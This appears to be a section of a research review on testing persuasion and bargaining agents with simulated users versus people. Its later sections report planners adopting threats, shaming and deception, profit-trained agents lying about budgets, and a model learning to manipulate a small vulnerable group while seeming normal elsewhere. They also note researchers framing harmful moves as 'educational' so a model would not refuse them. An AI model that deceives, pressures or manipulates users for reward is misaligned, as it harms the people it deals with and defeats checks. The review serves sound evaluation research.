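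Simulated sellers conceded much less on price than people did. In completed deals, they gave GDP-Zero, PRINCIPLES and METRO 25–33% of the discount those agents wanted, while people gave 83–85%. People who sold to the plain agent gave it the whole discount on average. The simulated sellers may have been too firm on price, or the volunteers may not have cared much about the price because they had no real bicycle to sell. The scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

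Other evidence on these tasks also suggests that simulation can show which agent is better. TRIP came first both in simulation and in Zhang and colleagues' trial with people, and GAIA stayed ahead of TRIP in its own small trial. In both cases, though, the winner was the researchers' own agent.

*DiPS* reports a reversal. Its agents play an emergency operator who phones residents to persuade them to leave before a wildfire arrives. One agent has only a plain prompt. Another also sees lines that successful human operators have used. The third, the adaptive agent, has five persuasion styles, each drawn from conversations with one kind of resident, such as a man who doesn't want to interrupt his work. Before each reply, a small model trained on past conversations picks the style that seems most likely to succeed given what the resident has just typed.

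The researchers tested all three agents on residents played by GPT-4o mini, then on people. Each person picked a character to play and talked to every agent, in random order. The percentages below weight the nine characters equally.

| Agent | Simulated residents | People | People convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81% | 74% | 42 of 54 |
| With retrieved examples | 78% | 68% | 35 of 54 |
| Adaptive | 63% | 79% | 44 of 54 |

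The three agents averaged 74% with both simulated residents and people, but the agent that did best with people did worst with simulated residents.

The reversal is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest. Participants chose characters unevenly, with 15 of the 54 playing a babysitter and two characters having only two players each. If every person is counted equally, the adaptive agent convinced just two more people than the plain agent did. In simulation, it succeeded in five fewer conversations than the plain agent, out of 27 for each. Either difference could be due to chance. The results for the agent with retrieved examples are a somewhat clearer warning that simulated results may not hold for people, because it was one conversation behind the plain agent in simulation and seven behind with people.

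Results for some characters changed greatly when people played them. One was Mary, a 77-year-old with arthritis and a small dog. In simulation, the agent with retrieved examples convinced her in all three of its attempts, and the adaptive agent failed in all three of its own. When eight people played Mary, the adaptive agent succeeded seven times and the other agent twice. Mary's results were the most extreme among the nine characters, so a repeat would probably find a smaller contrast.

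Human annotators decided the outcomes of the simulated conversations, so a faulty judge model didn't cause the reversal. GPT-4o mini would have been a poor replacement for the annotators. Given the same instructions, it agreed with a human annotator on 72% of 90 conversations (Cohen's kappa 0.42). It counted fewer conversations as successes than the annotator did (56% compared with 68%), often because it treated a conditional agreement as undecided. In one conversation, Mary agrees to pack her medicines and wait by the front door for a van due in 20 minutes. The annotator counted that as a success, but GPT-4o mini counted it as a "maybe".

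Agreement between the judge and the annotator also varied by agent. Kappa was 0.67 for the adaptive agent's conversations, 0.30 for those with retrieved examples and 0.22 for the plain agent's. Uneven agreement is a bigger problem for comparing agents than equal strictness towards all of them. The effect was small here. The judge scored the adaptive agent 10 points lower than the annotator did and each of the others about 13 points lower, and both ranked the three agents in the same order. But when two agents are close, an uneven error of a few points could decide which one wins.

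### Why conversations fail

The conversations with people in *DiPS* exposed two weaknesses. One was that the agents talked plausibly about help but didn't commit to providing any. One character, Ross, drives a van that has broken down with elderly passengers inside, some in wheelchairs. Human operators in an earlier study convinced Ross in 27 of 29 conversations, while the language-model operators did so in 9 of 18. In the example the researchers print from the earlier study, the human operator promises a vehicle almost at once. In one failed call, the plain agent keeps telling Ross to evacuate and claims that rescue units are too busy to come, until the participant protests, "I am calling emergency services, that's you!"

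The comparison with human operators isn't exact, because the residents they spoke to were experimenters playing recorded lines. The simulator did capture some of the difficulty, since simulated Rosses agreed in only 2 of 9 conversations. But it made the failure look different. In one simulated call that the researchers print, Ross hears that help will arrive in 15 to 20 minutes, thanks the operator and asks how to keep his passengers comfortable.

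The agents also did worse when people made new demands or otherwise departed from the expected script, succeeding in 47–60% of those conversations, compared with 77–84% of those in which participants behaved as expected. A real person may think of a new objection after hearing a good answer to the first, but the simulated residents had little chance to depart from the script. Their prompt told them to raise only the concerns in their profile, to agree clearly once the operator had dealt with those, and not to keep asking for details.

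*Lost in Simulation* looked at who was responsible when a task failed. The authors read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty.

| Who was at fault | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

People misunderstood things, were ambiguous or did only part of the task. A developer working from the simulated failures would focus on the agent's own mistakes, but with people the agent more often needs to notice that the customer has made a mistake.

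Zhou and colleagues describe ways in which a model playing the customer is easier for an agent to deal with than a person. People typed three words or fewer in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o as the customer. People also gave information in small pieces, while simulators tended to supply it all at once. When an agent pulled up the wrong booking, one person typed "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, wrote that it was unsure which booking was right, and asked the agent to add three bags to the wrong one anyway.

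They combine such differences into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. For each habit, with a rate of *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

The index of how closely simulated users match people averages scores for four groups of habits with two further scores, for how well the simulator predicts the agent's success and how closely its ratings of the agent match people's. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives GPT-4o a politeness score of 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100 on the full index, while groups of people compared with each other averaged 92.7. Much of the index comes from counting words, so it would miss a complaint in unusual language.

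People's judgments of success also differed from the benchmark's scores. People considered 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the program gives full marks for correctly refusing a request that the shop's policy forbids, which few customers would call a success. Automatic scores for bargaining and donations avoid that problem, but they also don't measure how the user felt.

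Yang and colleagues print a charity conversation that counts as a success by the usual scoring, even though the user was trying to leave. The agent, PRINCIPLES, spends its first turns asking about the user's day. The user asks what it wants, then types "ok bye". The agent carries on with a story about a $2 donation, and the user replies "quickly, im in a hurry", gives 50 cents and leaves. The paper doesn't specify whether this user is a person, but the typing suggests it. Participants in the study also complained that most of the agents kept repeating formulaic requests for money. Another agent, METRO, sometimes responded to a refusal by asking whether the user would share the charity's posts on social media instead.

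### Giving simulated users reasons to refuse

*DiPS* gave its simulated residents explicit reasons to refuse, because the earlier versions may have obscured the benefits of adapting to each person. Ross now wouldn't agree without a definite plan for transport. Bob, who was working from home, wanted the operator to weigh the danger of staying against what he would lose by leaving his work. With these residents, in 50 conversations per agent, the adaptive agent scored highest at 92%, compared with 88% for the plain agent and 78% for the one with retrieved examples.

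They conclude that a test without persistent resistance can conceal what an adaptive agent is good at. But when they introduced the new residents, they also improved the adaptive agent by giving it a written description of the chosen strategy, including residents' likely concerns. Without that description, it scored below the plain agent (80% in one of the paper's tables and 84% in another). So the new residents alone didn't reproduce the ranking found with people. The adaptive agent led only when it had the description, and its lead was two conversations.

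The reasons to refuse don't seem to have made the residents harder to convince, either. The plain agent scored 77% with the original ten residents and 88% with the revised ones, though the judging had changed too. The researchers revised the residents after seeing the human results, so the match with those results isn't independent confirmation. That would take a new trial with people, which they plan to run.

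Zhou and colleagues tried a more general instruction. They told GPT-5 mini, which played the customer in 50 tasks, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The first four rows of the table give percentages of the customer's turns.

| | People | Default prompt | Told to push back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words | 11 | 44 | 28 |
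| Uncertainty | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Emotion | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Change of approach | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Gap in agent's success rate (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Similarity to people (out of 100) | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite, which made it more like people, but it also became far too hesitant, and it expressed less emotion than before despite the instruction to show frustration. Its overall similarity to people fell, and the agent's success rates with it moved further from the agent's success rates with people. This was one prompt for one model, and a different prompt might work better. But tests of bargaining and persuasion rely on similar instructions to make a language model resist, so they may have the same problem.

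### Which people are hard to persuade

The 2024 protocol was meant to show which kinds of user an agent fails with. Neither trial with people on these tasks was large enough to check that, and results from the two sets of simulated users conflict. PPDPP persuaded 18% of agreeable donors and 47% of open ones in Zhang and colleagues' test, but 98% and 80% in Yang and colleagues'. The deal rate with agreeable sellers was 40% in the first test and 55% in the second, while the rate with open sellers was 76% and 28%. The two studies used the same labels, though their prompts and checks differed. If agreeable donors can be one of the hardest groups to persuade in one simulation and the easiest in another, there is no reason to expect either ranking to hold for people.

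Real groups of people get different results from the same agent. In *Lost in Simulation*, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, and 39.4% for Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people. The overall difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Race and dialect went together in the sample, so the study can't show which mattered.

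Results with simulated customers also matched human results less closely for some groups than for others. The average gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. Among people under 35, the agent had similar success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria (43–46%), with gaps of 16 to 19 points.

Adding a typical name and a city to the simulator's prompt had no consistent effect. It reduced the gap by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya and left it almost unchanged for Nigeria. The researchers noticed no obvious differences in how these simulated customers wrote. A label in the prompt can therefore change the results without making the simulated user more like the people it describes. The same may be true of a label such as "neuroticism".

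### What carries over to users who resist

We can't tell from the customer-service studies whether simulated sellers and donors will be too cooperative or too resistant. The simulated users in those studies were too cooperative because they hadn't been instructed to resist. Giving them a menu of resisting strategies makes them more resistant, by an amount that depends on the prompt, the scoring and the model playing the user. In the charity task, the simulated results for a plain agent were 9% and 62%, and the result with people was between the two.

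The analysis of who was at fault doesn't transfer well to negotiation, either. A customer who leaves out an order number makes the task harder for both sides, but a seller who keeps quiet about their lowest price is bargaining sensibly.

The models' habits probably carry over, since they come from how language models write and follow instructions, not from the task. A simulated donor is likely to state each objection in a full sentence, accept a good answer and stay until the end. Someone who types "no", ignores the reply and asks about something else would test an agent in ways that these simulations rarely do. *DiPS* provides the most relevant evidence, because the agents' success rates fell sharply when conversations went off script, and the people in those conversations had reasons to resist.

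The people in these trials are an imperfect standard. Nobody in the wildfire study had a house to lose, and the volunteers in Yang and colleagues' trial weren't selling anything. Real stakes can change what people do. In the original charity study, nearly half of those who agreed to donate didn't keep their promise in full. In Zhou and colleagues' study, a language model also screened the conversations for how well people had played their part. One author checked 51 of its decisions and considered 40 of the conversations acceptable, but the model had rejected 6 of those 40. Such screening could remove some of the awkward behaviour that simulators lack.

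Zhou and colleagues suggest running every agent against simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. For bargaining and persuasion, even this smaller trial with people would need to be larger than any so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60%, a trial needs about 95 conversations per agent, each with a different person. To detect a difference between 50% and 60%, it needs nearly 390 per agent. Paying sellers more for a higher price and letting donors keep whatever they don't give would give participants a reason to resist without being told to.

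## What planners learn from a simulated user

An agent's success rate doesn't show how it got its deals or donations. This matters most for agents such as PPDPP and TRIP, whose planners practise on simulated users, because practice reinforces whatever moves those users give in to. *Simulated Rewards, Skewed Strategies* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines which moves such planners come to favour and which part of the simulation is responsible.

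They tested four planners on bargaining, charity persuasion and emotional support, where the agent tries to comfort someone in distress. Besides PPDPP and TRIP, they used GDP-Zero, which searches before each move instead of training, and DPDP, which uses a small trained planner for routine moments and a search like GDP-Zero's for difficult ones. The agents, users and judges ran on GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Qwen 32B. For comparison, they also tested ProCoT and a plain prompt to pick the most suitable move.

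### Two measures of narrowness

Li and colleagues used entropy in *MADS* to measure variety in simulated customers. It can also show how evenly an agent spreads its turns across its possible moves. If *p* is each move's share of the turns, entropy in bits is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. For a buyer with four possible moves, using each a quarter of the time gives 2 bits. Making a counteroffer 70% of the time and using the other three moves 10% each gives 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322, or about 1.36 bits. Always making a counteroffer gives 0.

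Low entropy isn't a fault if most moments really do call for a counteroffer. Preference bias allows for this by comparing each choice with the right one. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?*, devised the measure for emotional support, taking the strategies that human supporters had used as the right answers. Whenever a model picks move *i* but the right answer was *j*, they count a win for *i* over *j*. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rate competitors from match results, turns these wins into a strength *s*ᵢ for each move, scaled so that the average is 1. Preference bias is the standard deviation of the strengths across the *N* moves:

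*B* = √(Σ (*s*ᵢ − 1)² / *N*)

A planner with two moves might make a counteroffer 30 times when it should have asked a question, and ask a question 10 times when it should have made a counteroffer. The strengths are in the ratio 3 to 1, so they are 1.5 and 0.5, and *B* is 0.5. If the planner had made both mistakes equally often, *B* would be 0, regardless of the total number of mistakes.

Huang and colleagues don't explain how they identified the right move in simulated conversations, which had no human supporter or buyer. They also don't give the number of moves or the base of the logarithm. Zhang and colleagues' charity menu has ten moves, which would have an entropy of 3.32 bits if all were equally common, yet one of ProCoT's charity scores is 4.08. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing agents than as absolute values.

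### Which planners narrowed their choices

The table shows preference bias averaged over the three models, calculated from the published scores. None of these users had personas.

| Agent | Bargaining | Charity | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.18 | 1.14 | 1.22 |
| ProCoT | 1.74 | 0.90 | 1.53 |
| PPDPP | 2.31 | 2.50 | 1.45 |
| TRIP | 1.63 | 1.86 | 1.57 |
| GDP-Zero | 1.91 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
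| DPDP | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.08 |

PPDPP and TRIP were more biased than the plain prompt on every task with every model. The most extreme case was PPDPP in the charity task with GPT-4.1, where its entropy was 0.26, compared with 2.08 for the plain prompt. An entropy of 0.26 means that one move made up at least 92% of the planner's choices.

When the simulated users had no personas, TRIP had the lowest average bias of the four planners in bargaining. Huang and colleagues describe PPDPP and TRIP as consistently the most biased in their main comparison, but there they take TRIP's scores from users with personas and the other planners' scores from users without them.

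Practice on simulated users can't explain all the bias either. ProCoT involves no training or simulated practice, yet it was more biased than the plain prompt in bargaining. GDP-Zero and DPDP were less biased than the plain prompt in emotional support.

Using a trained planner doesn't by itself cause preference bias. Kang and colleagues trained one only to imitate human supporters, on data in which every strategy was equally common, and it cut ChatGPT's preference bias from 1.38 to 0.36. PPDPP is also trained to imitate people before it goes through reinforcement learning, so measuring its bias between the two stages would show how much the reinforcement learning adds.

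### Swapping the models

To find the source of the preferences, Huang and colleagues tried every assignment of the three models to the roles of agent, user and judge. That made 27 assignments for each planner and task, or 324 experiments. They compared the resulting mixes of moves with a convergence score, which is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two mixes *P* and *Q* with average *M*, and with *H* for entropy,

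convergence = 1 − [*H*(*M*) − (*H*(*P*) + *H*(*Q*)) / 2]

Convergence ranges from 0 for mixes with no move in common to 1 for identical mixes. Suppose one planner makes counteroffers 90% of the time and asks questions 10% of the time, while another does the reverse. Their average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each planner's own entropy is 0.47 bits, so the convergence is also 0.47.

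In bargaining, changing only the model that played the seller gave convergence scores of 0.2 to 0.4, a bigger difference than in that example. Changing only the agent's model or only the judge's gave 0.6 to 0.8. In emotional support, changing the user's model gave 0.1 to 0.3. The results for the judge are less clear, because the researchers report scores of 0.4 for charity and 0.8 for emotional support but then explain why judges should agree more in charity, which contradicts those scores.

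A planner that adapts to its users should learn different moves from different users, so this sensitivity isn't bad in itself. But here the simulators played the same roles in the same tasks. If planners trained on GPT-4.1's sellers and Qwen's sellers learn very different habits, those habits can't all suit the same human sellers.

*Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) gives a likely reason for the differences. Models playing users with the same personas and instructions varied greatly in strictness, and DeepSeek-V3.2 turned down nearly every attempt by two small untrained agents. The paper's training method still improved agents' results with every simulator tested, including ones they hadn't practised on.

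### Personas did not reduce the bias

Zhang and colleagues trained TRIP on varied personas so that it wouldn't adapt to a single user. Huang and colleagues built personas from the same personality traits and decision-making styles, then compared each planner's preference bias with and without the personas. They made 36 comparisons across four planners, three models and three tasks.

Bias scores were higher with personas than without them in all 36 comparisons, by an average of 0.28. With GPT-4.1 in bargaining, TRIP's score rose from 1.87 to 2.51. The largest increase was GDP-Zero's in emotional support, from 1.20 to 2.17, though the paper's text attributes it to PPDPP. With Llama in the charity task, GDP-Zero's score rose only from 1.70 to 1.73.

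The researchers conclude that personas make bias worse, but their significance test, which they don't name, found no difference. Bias rose in all 36 comparisons, which would be very unlikely by chance if the comparisons were independent, but they share planners, models and probably personas. The results are good evidence that personas didn't reduce the bias, but only weak evidence that they increased it.

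This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that varied practice users raised TRIP's success rate, because a planner can win over more users while relying on fewer moves. Huang and colleagues suggest that personas make users more predictable. A donor described as logical might donate whenever the planner mentions the charity's credentials, so the planner would learn to mention them. Huang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but their experiment logs could be used to check whether each type of donor had a move that nearly always worked.

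### Offering planners threats and deception

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues added inappropriate moves to the planners' menus and watched how often the planners chose them over ten rounds of training. GPT-4.1 ran the simulation, and the researchers presented these moves in the prompts as educational or experimental to stop it from refusing or toning them down. In a preliminary check, the model followed the instructions 81–86% of the time.

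| Task | Inappropriate moves on offer | Moves linked to higher success |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Threats, aggressive demands, subjective criticism | Threats |
| Emotional support | Minimising the problem, interrupting, confronting, giving orders | Giving orders, minimising |
| Charity | Asking too often, coercion, shaming, deception | Shaming, asking too often |

Both planners in this experiment used the inappropriate moves more as training went on, and success often rose too. But success normally rises during training, so the threats may not have caused any of the deals. Training the same planners without the inappropriate moves would show how much those moves contributed.

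The researchers print one of the bargaining conversations. The buyer offers $380 for a sofa and loveseat, and the seller asks for $550. When the buyer calls the style bulky and the fabric dated, the seller drops to $520. The buyer then warns that if the set doesn't sell, the seller may have to pay movers to clear the space. The seller drops to $500, calls that "the least I prefer", and then offers $480. The buyer names $420 as the final price and stays there while the seller drops to $450 and then $430. The seller accepts after the buyer says "$420 right now or no deal".

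After naming a price, the seller lowered it in every reply, six times in all. A person might have stopped replying after the remark about the movers, or waited for another buyer. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports that simulated users rarely become frustrated or lose interest. But a person might also have been glad to get rid of the sofa, and one selected conversation can't show how often sellers give in like this.

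The labels in this conversation are also questionable. "Right now or no deal" counts as a threat, although it is ordinary haggling, and human buyers often criticise the goods. The buyer's claim that similar sets have recently sold for around $430 counts as an acceptable move called "inform", but nothing in the printed conversation supports it. If the model invented the claim, it was probably the most dishonest thing the buyer said.

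### Dishonesty without a menu

Planners can learn dishonest behaviour without being given a list of bad tactics. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to bargain with profit as its only reward. The buyer and seller each had a private price limit. In each round, both named a price and sent a message, and they had a deal once the buyer's price reached the seller's. A judge model that knew both limits scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful, even at the agent's own expense).

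Training the seller raised prices by 35–47% of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits and lowered the seller's honesty score by up to 0.72. In one version, the untrained buyer paid more than its limit on average, so it was losing money. Such deals would raise a seller's success rate, but a real buyer with a fixed budget would refuse them. Training didn't cause all of the dishonesty, since five models without this training, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also scored well below the midpoint on honesty when they knew the other side's limit.

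Some of what agents learn this way also works on people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had small models write sales pitches for simulated customers with 20 personas, and trained the models on the customers' choices and comments. One model's new pitches beat its old ones 55.9% of the time with simulated customers, and people chose them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. This increase is small and may not explain why people preferred the new pitches, but a trial that recorded only people's choices would have missed it.

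### When a few moves are enough

A planner that relies on a few moves may have found the best ones. Yang and colleagues report that the strategies METRO learned from human bargaining were much less varied than those it learned from charity persuasion. A buyer may not need many moves beyond opening low and conceding slowly.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer against a simulated seller with a secret minimum price. A program blocked any seller reply that went below that price, and either side could quit. Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers, and sellers walked away. It then raised its opening offers, and later lowered them again once it had become better at keeping the seller talking. In one conversation, with a budget of $56 for a product listed at $70, it offered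 $10, then $25, then $30, and got the deal at $30.

The same approach worked against a stronger seller that the buyer had never faced, played by GPT-5.4. The trained buyer captured 41% of the available surplus, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer captured 18%. But the trained buyer made fewer deals (75% compared with 91%), so it would have looked worse on success rate alone.

The evidence that bias makes an agent worse is mixed and comes mainly from emotional support. When Kang and colleagues added their imitation-trained planner to ChatGPT, annotators preferred the new replies to the originals for overall satisfaction, 61% to 25%. But they also preferred the replies that ChatGPT had revised using its own feedback, 51% to 25%, even though these revisions raised preference bias from 1.38 to 1.53. Bias is a reason to examine an agent more closely, but it doesn't prove that the agent is worse.

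Bias acquired in training doesn't necessarily invalidate a test. If none of the agents has practised on the simulated users, none has an advantage from having learned those users' weaknesses. TRIP's original test didn't meet this condition. Huang and colleagues measured which moves planners chose, not whether biased planners ranked too high, so their results don't show how much the bias affects published rankings.

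### Possible remedies

Huang and colleagues suggest several remedies but don't test them. One is to reward a planner for variety as well as success. But if the variety reward is simply for entropy, the planner gains by using bad moves as often as good ones. With eleven ordinary moves and three inappropriate ones, using all of them equally would make 21% of its choices inappropriate. Rewarding the planner for choosing the moves people use in similar situations would be safer, but it would discourage the planner from finding better ones. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, take a middle course by rewarding both the right choice of strategy and a measure of confidence based on entropy.

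Another suggestion is to train simulated users to counter the moves the planner uses most. This would stop a simulated seller from conceding every time the buyer repeats a threat, but the seller might learn never to sell, which is also the risk with GAIA's trained resister. Giving the seller a fixed minimum price and the option to quit avoids that risk. The sofa seller lacked a firm minimum, and perhaps also the option to quit.

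Those rules don't make the agent honest. The buyer that paid $30 had told the seller, "I can go no higher", with $26 of its budget left. Removing threats and deception from the agent's list of moves wouldn't prevent this either, because the language model can make a false claim in almost any move, as TRIP did when it told a personal story about a $100 donation it had made up.

Varying the simulated user can reduce a planner's dependence on one user's quirks. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained with two versions of a simulator, one whose replies barely varied and one whose replies varied more. The agent trained with the more predictable version earned higher training rewards, but its real ability got worse as it adapted to that simulator. Testing with a different model as the user exposed the problem. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) instead proposes training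 the simulator to behave more like real users, which requires records of real conversations.

Safety training and filtering can fail to stop a model from learning harmful behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on approval and disapproval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but didn't reduce the harmful behaviour much. Using a language model to remove problematic conversations helped more, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

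Huang and colleagues also recommend involving people. That is the best check on whether a seller would put up with a threat, but people can't report a lie they haven't noticed, so someone would also have to compare the agent's claims with the facts.

### What to record besides success

Some useful records need no new conversations:

- **Moves by type of user.** Entropy calculated over all users can't separate an agent that adapts from one that chooses at random. Suppose one agent always tells personal stories to half the donors and always gives facts to the other half, while another tosses a coin each time. Both have an entropy of 1 bit overall. Within each type of donor, the entropy is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Subtracting the average within types from the overall figure gives 1 bit of tailoring for the first agent and none for the second.
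- **False claims.** The agent's prompt lists what it knows about the item or charity. A checker can mark claims that go beyond those facts, along with false statements about the agent's budget or past donations.
- **Pressure before the agreement.** A test can report how many successes followed a threat, shaming or repeated requests after a clear refusal. If most of an agent's lead disappears without those conversations, its success rate with people is doubtful.
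- **The user's concessions.** A seller who lowers the price in every reply, or goes below a stated minimum, is a warning about the simulator as much as the agent.

Rare behaviour needs a separate check. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, the model that Williams and colleagues trained learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. In a test with 300 users, 2% would be six users, and their conversations would hardly affect an average across the whole group.
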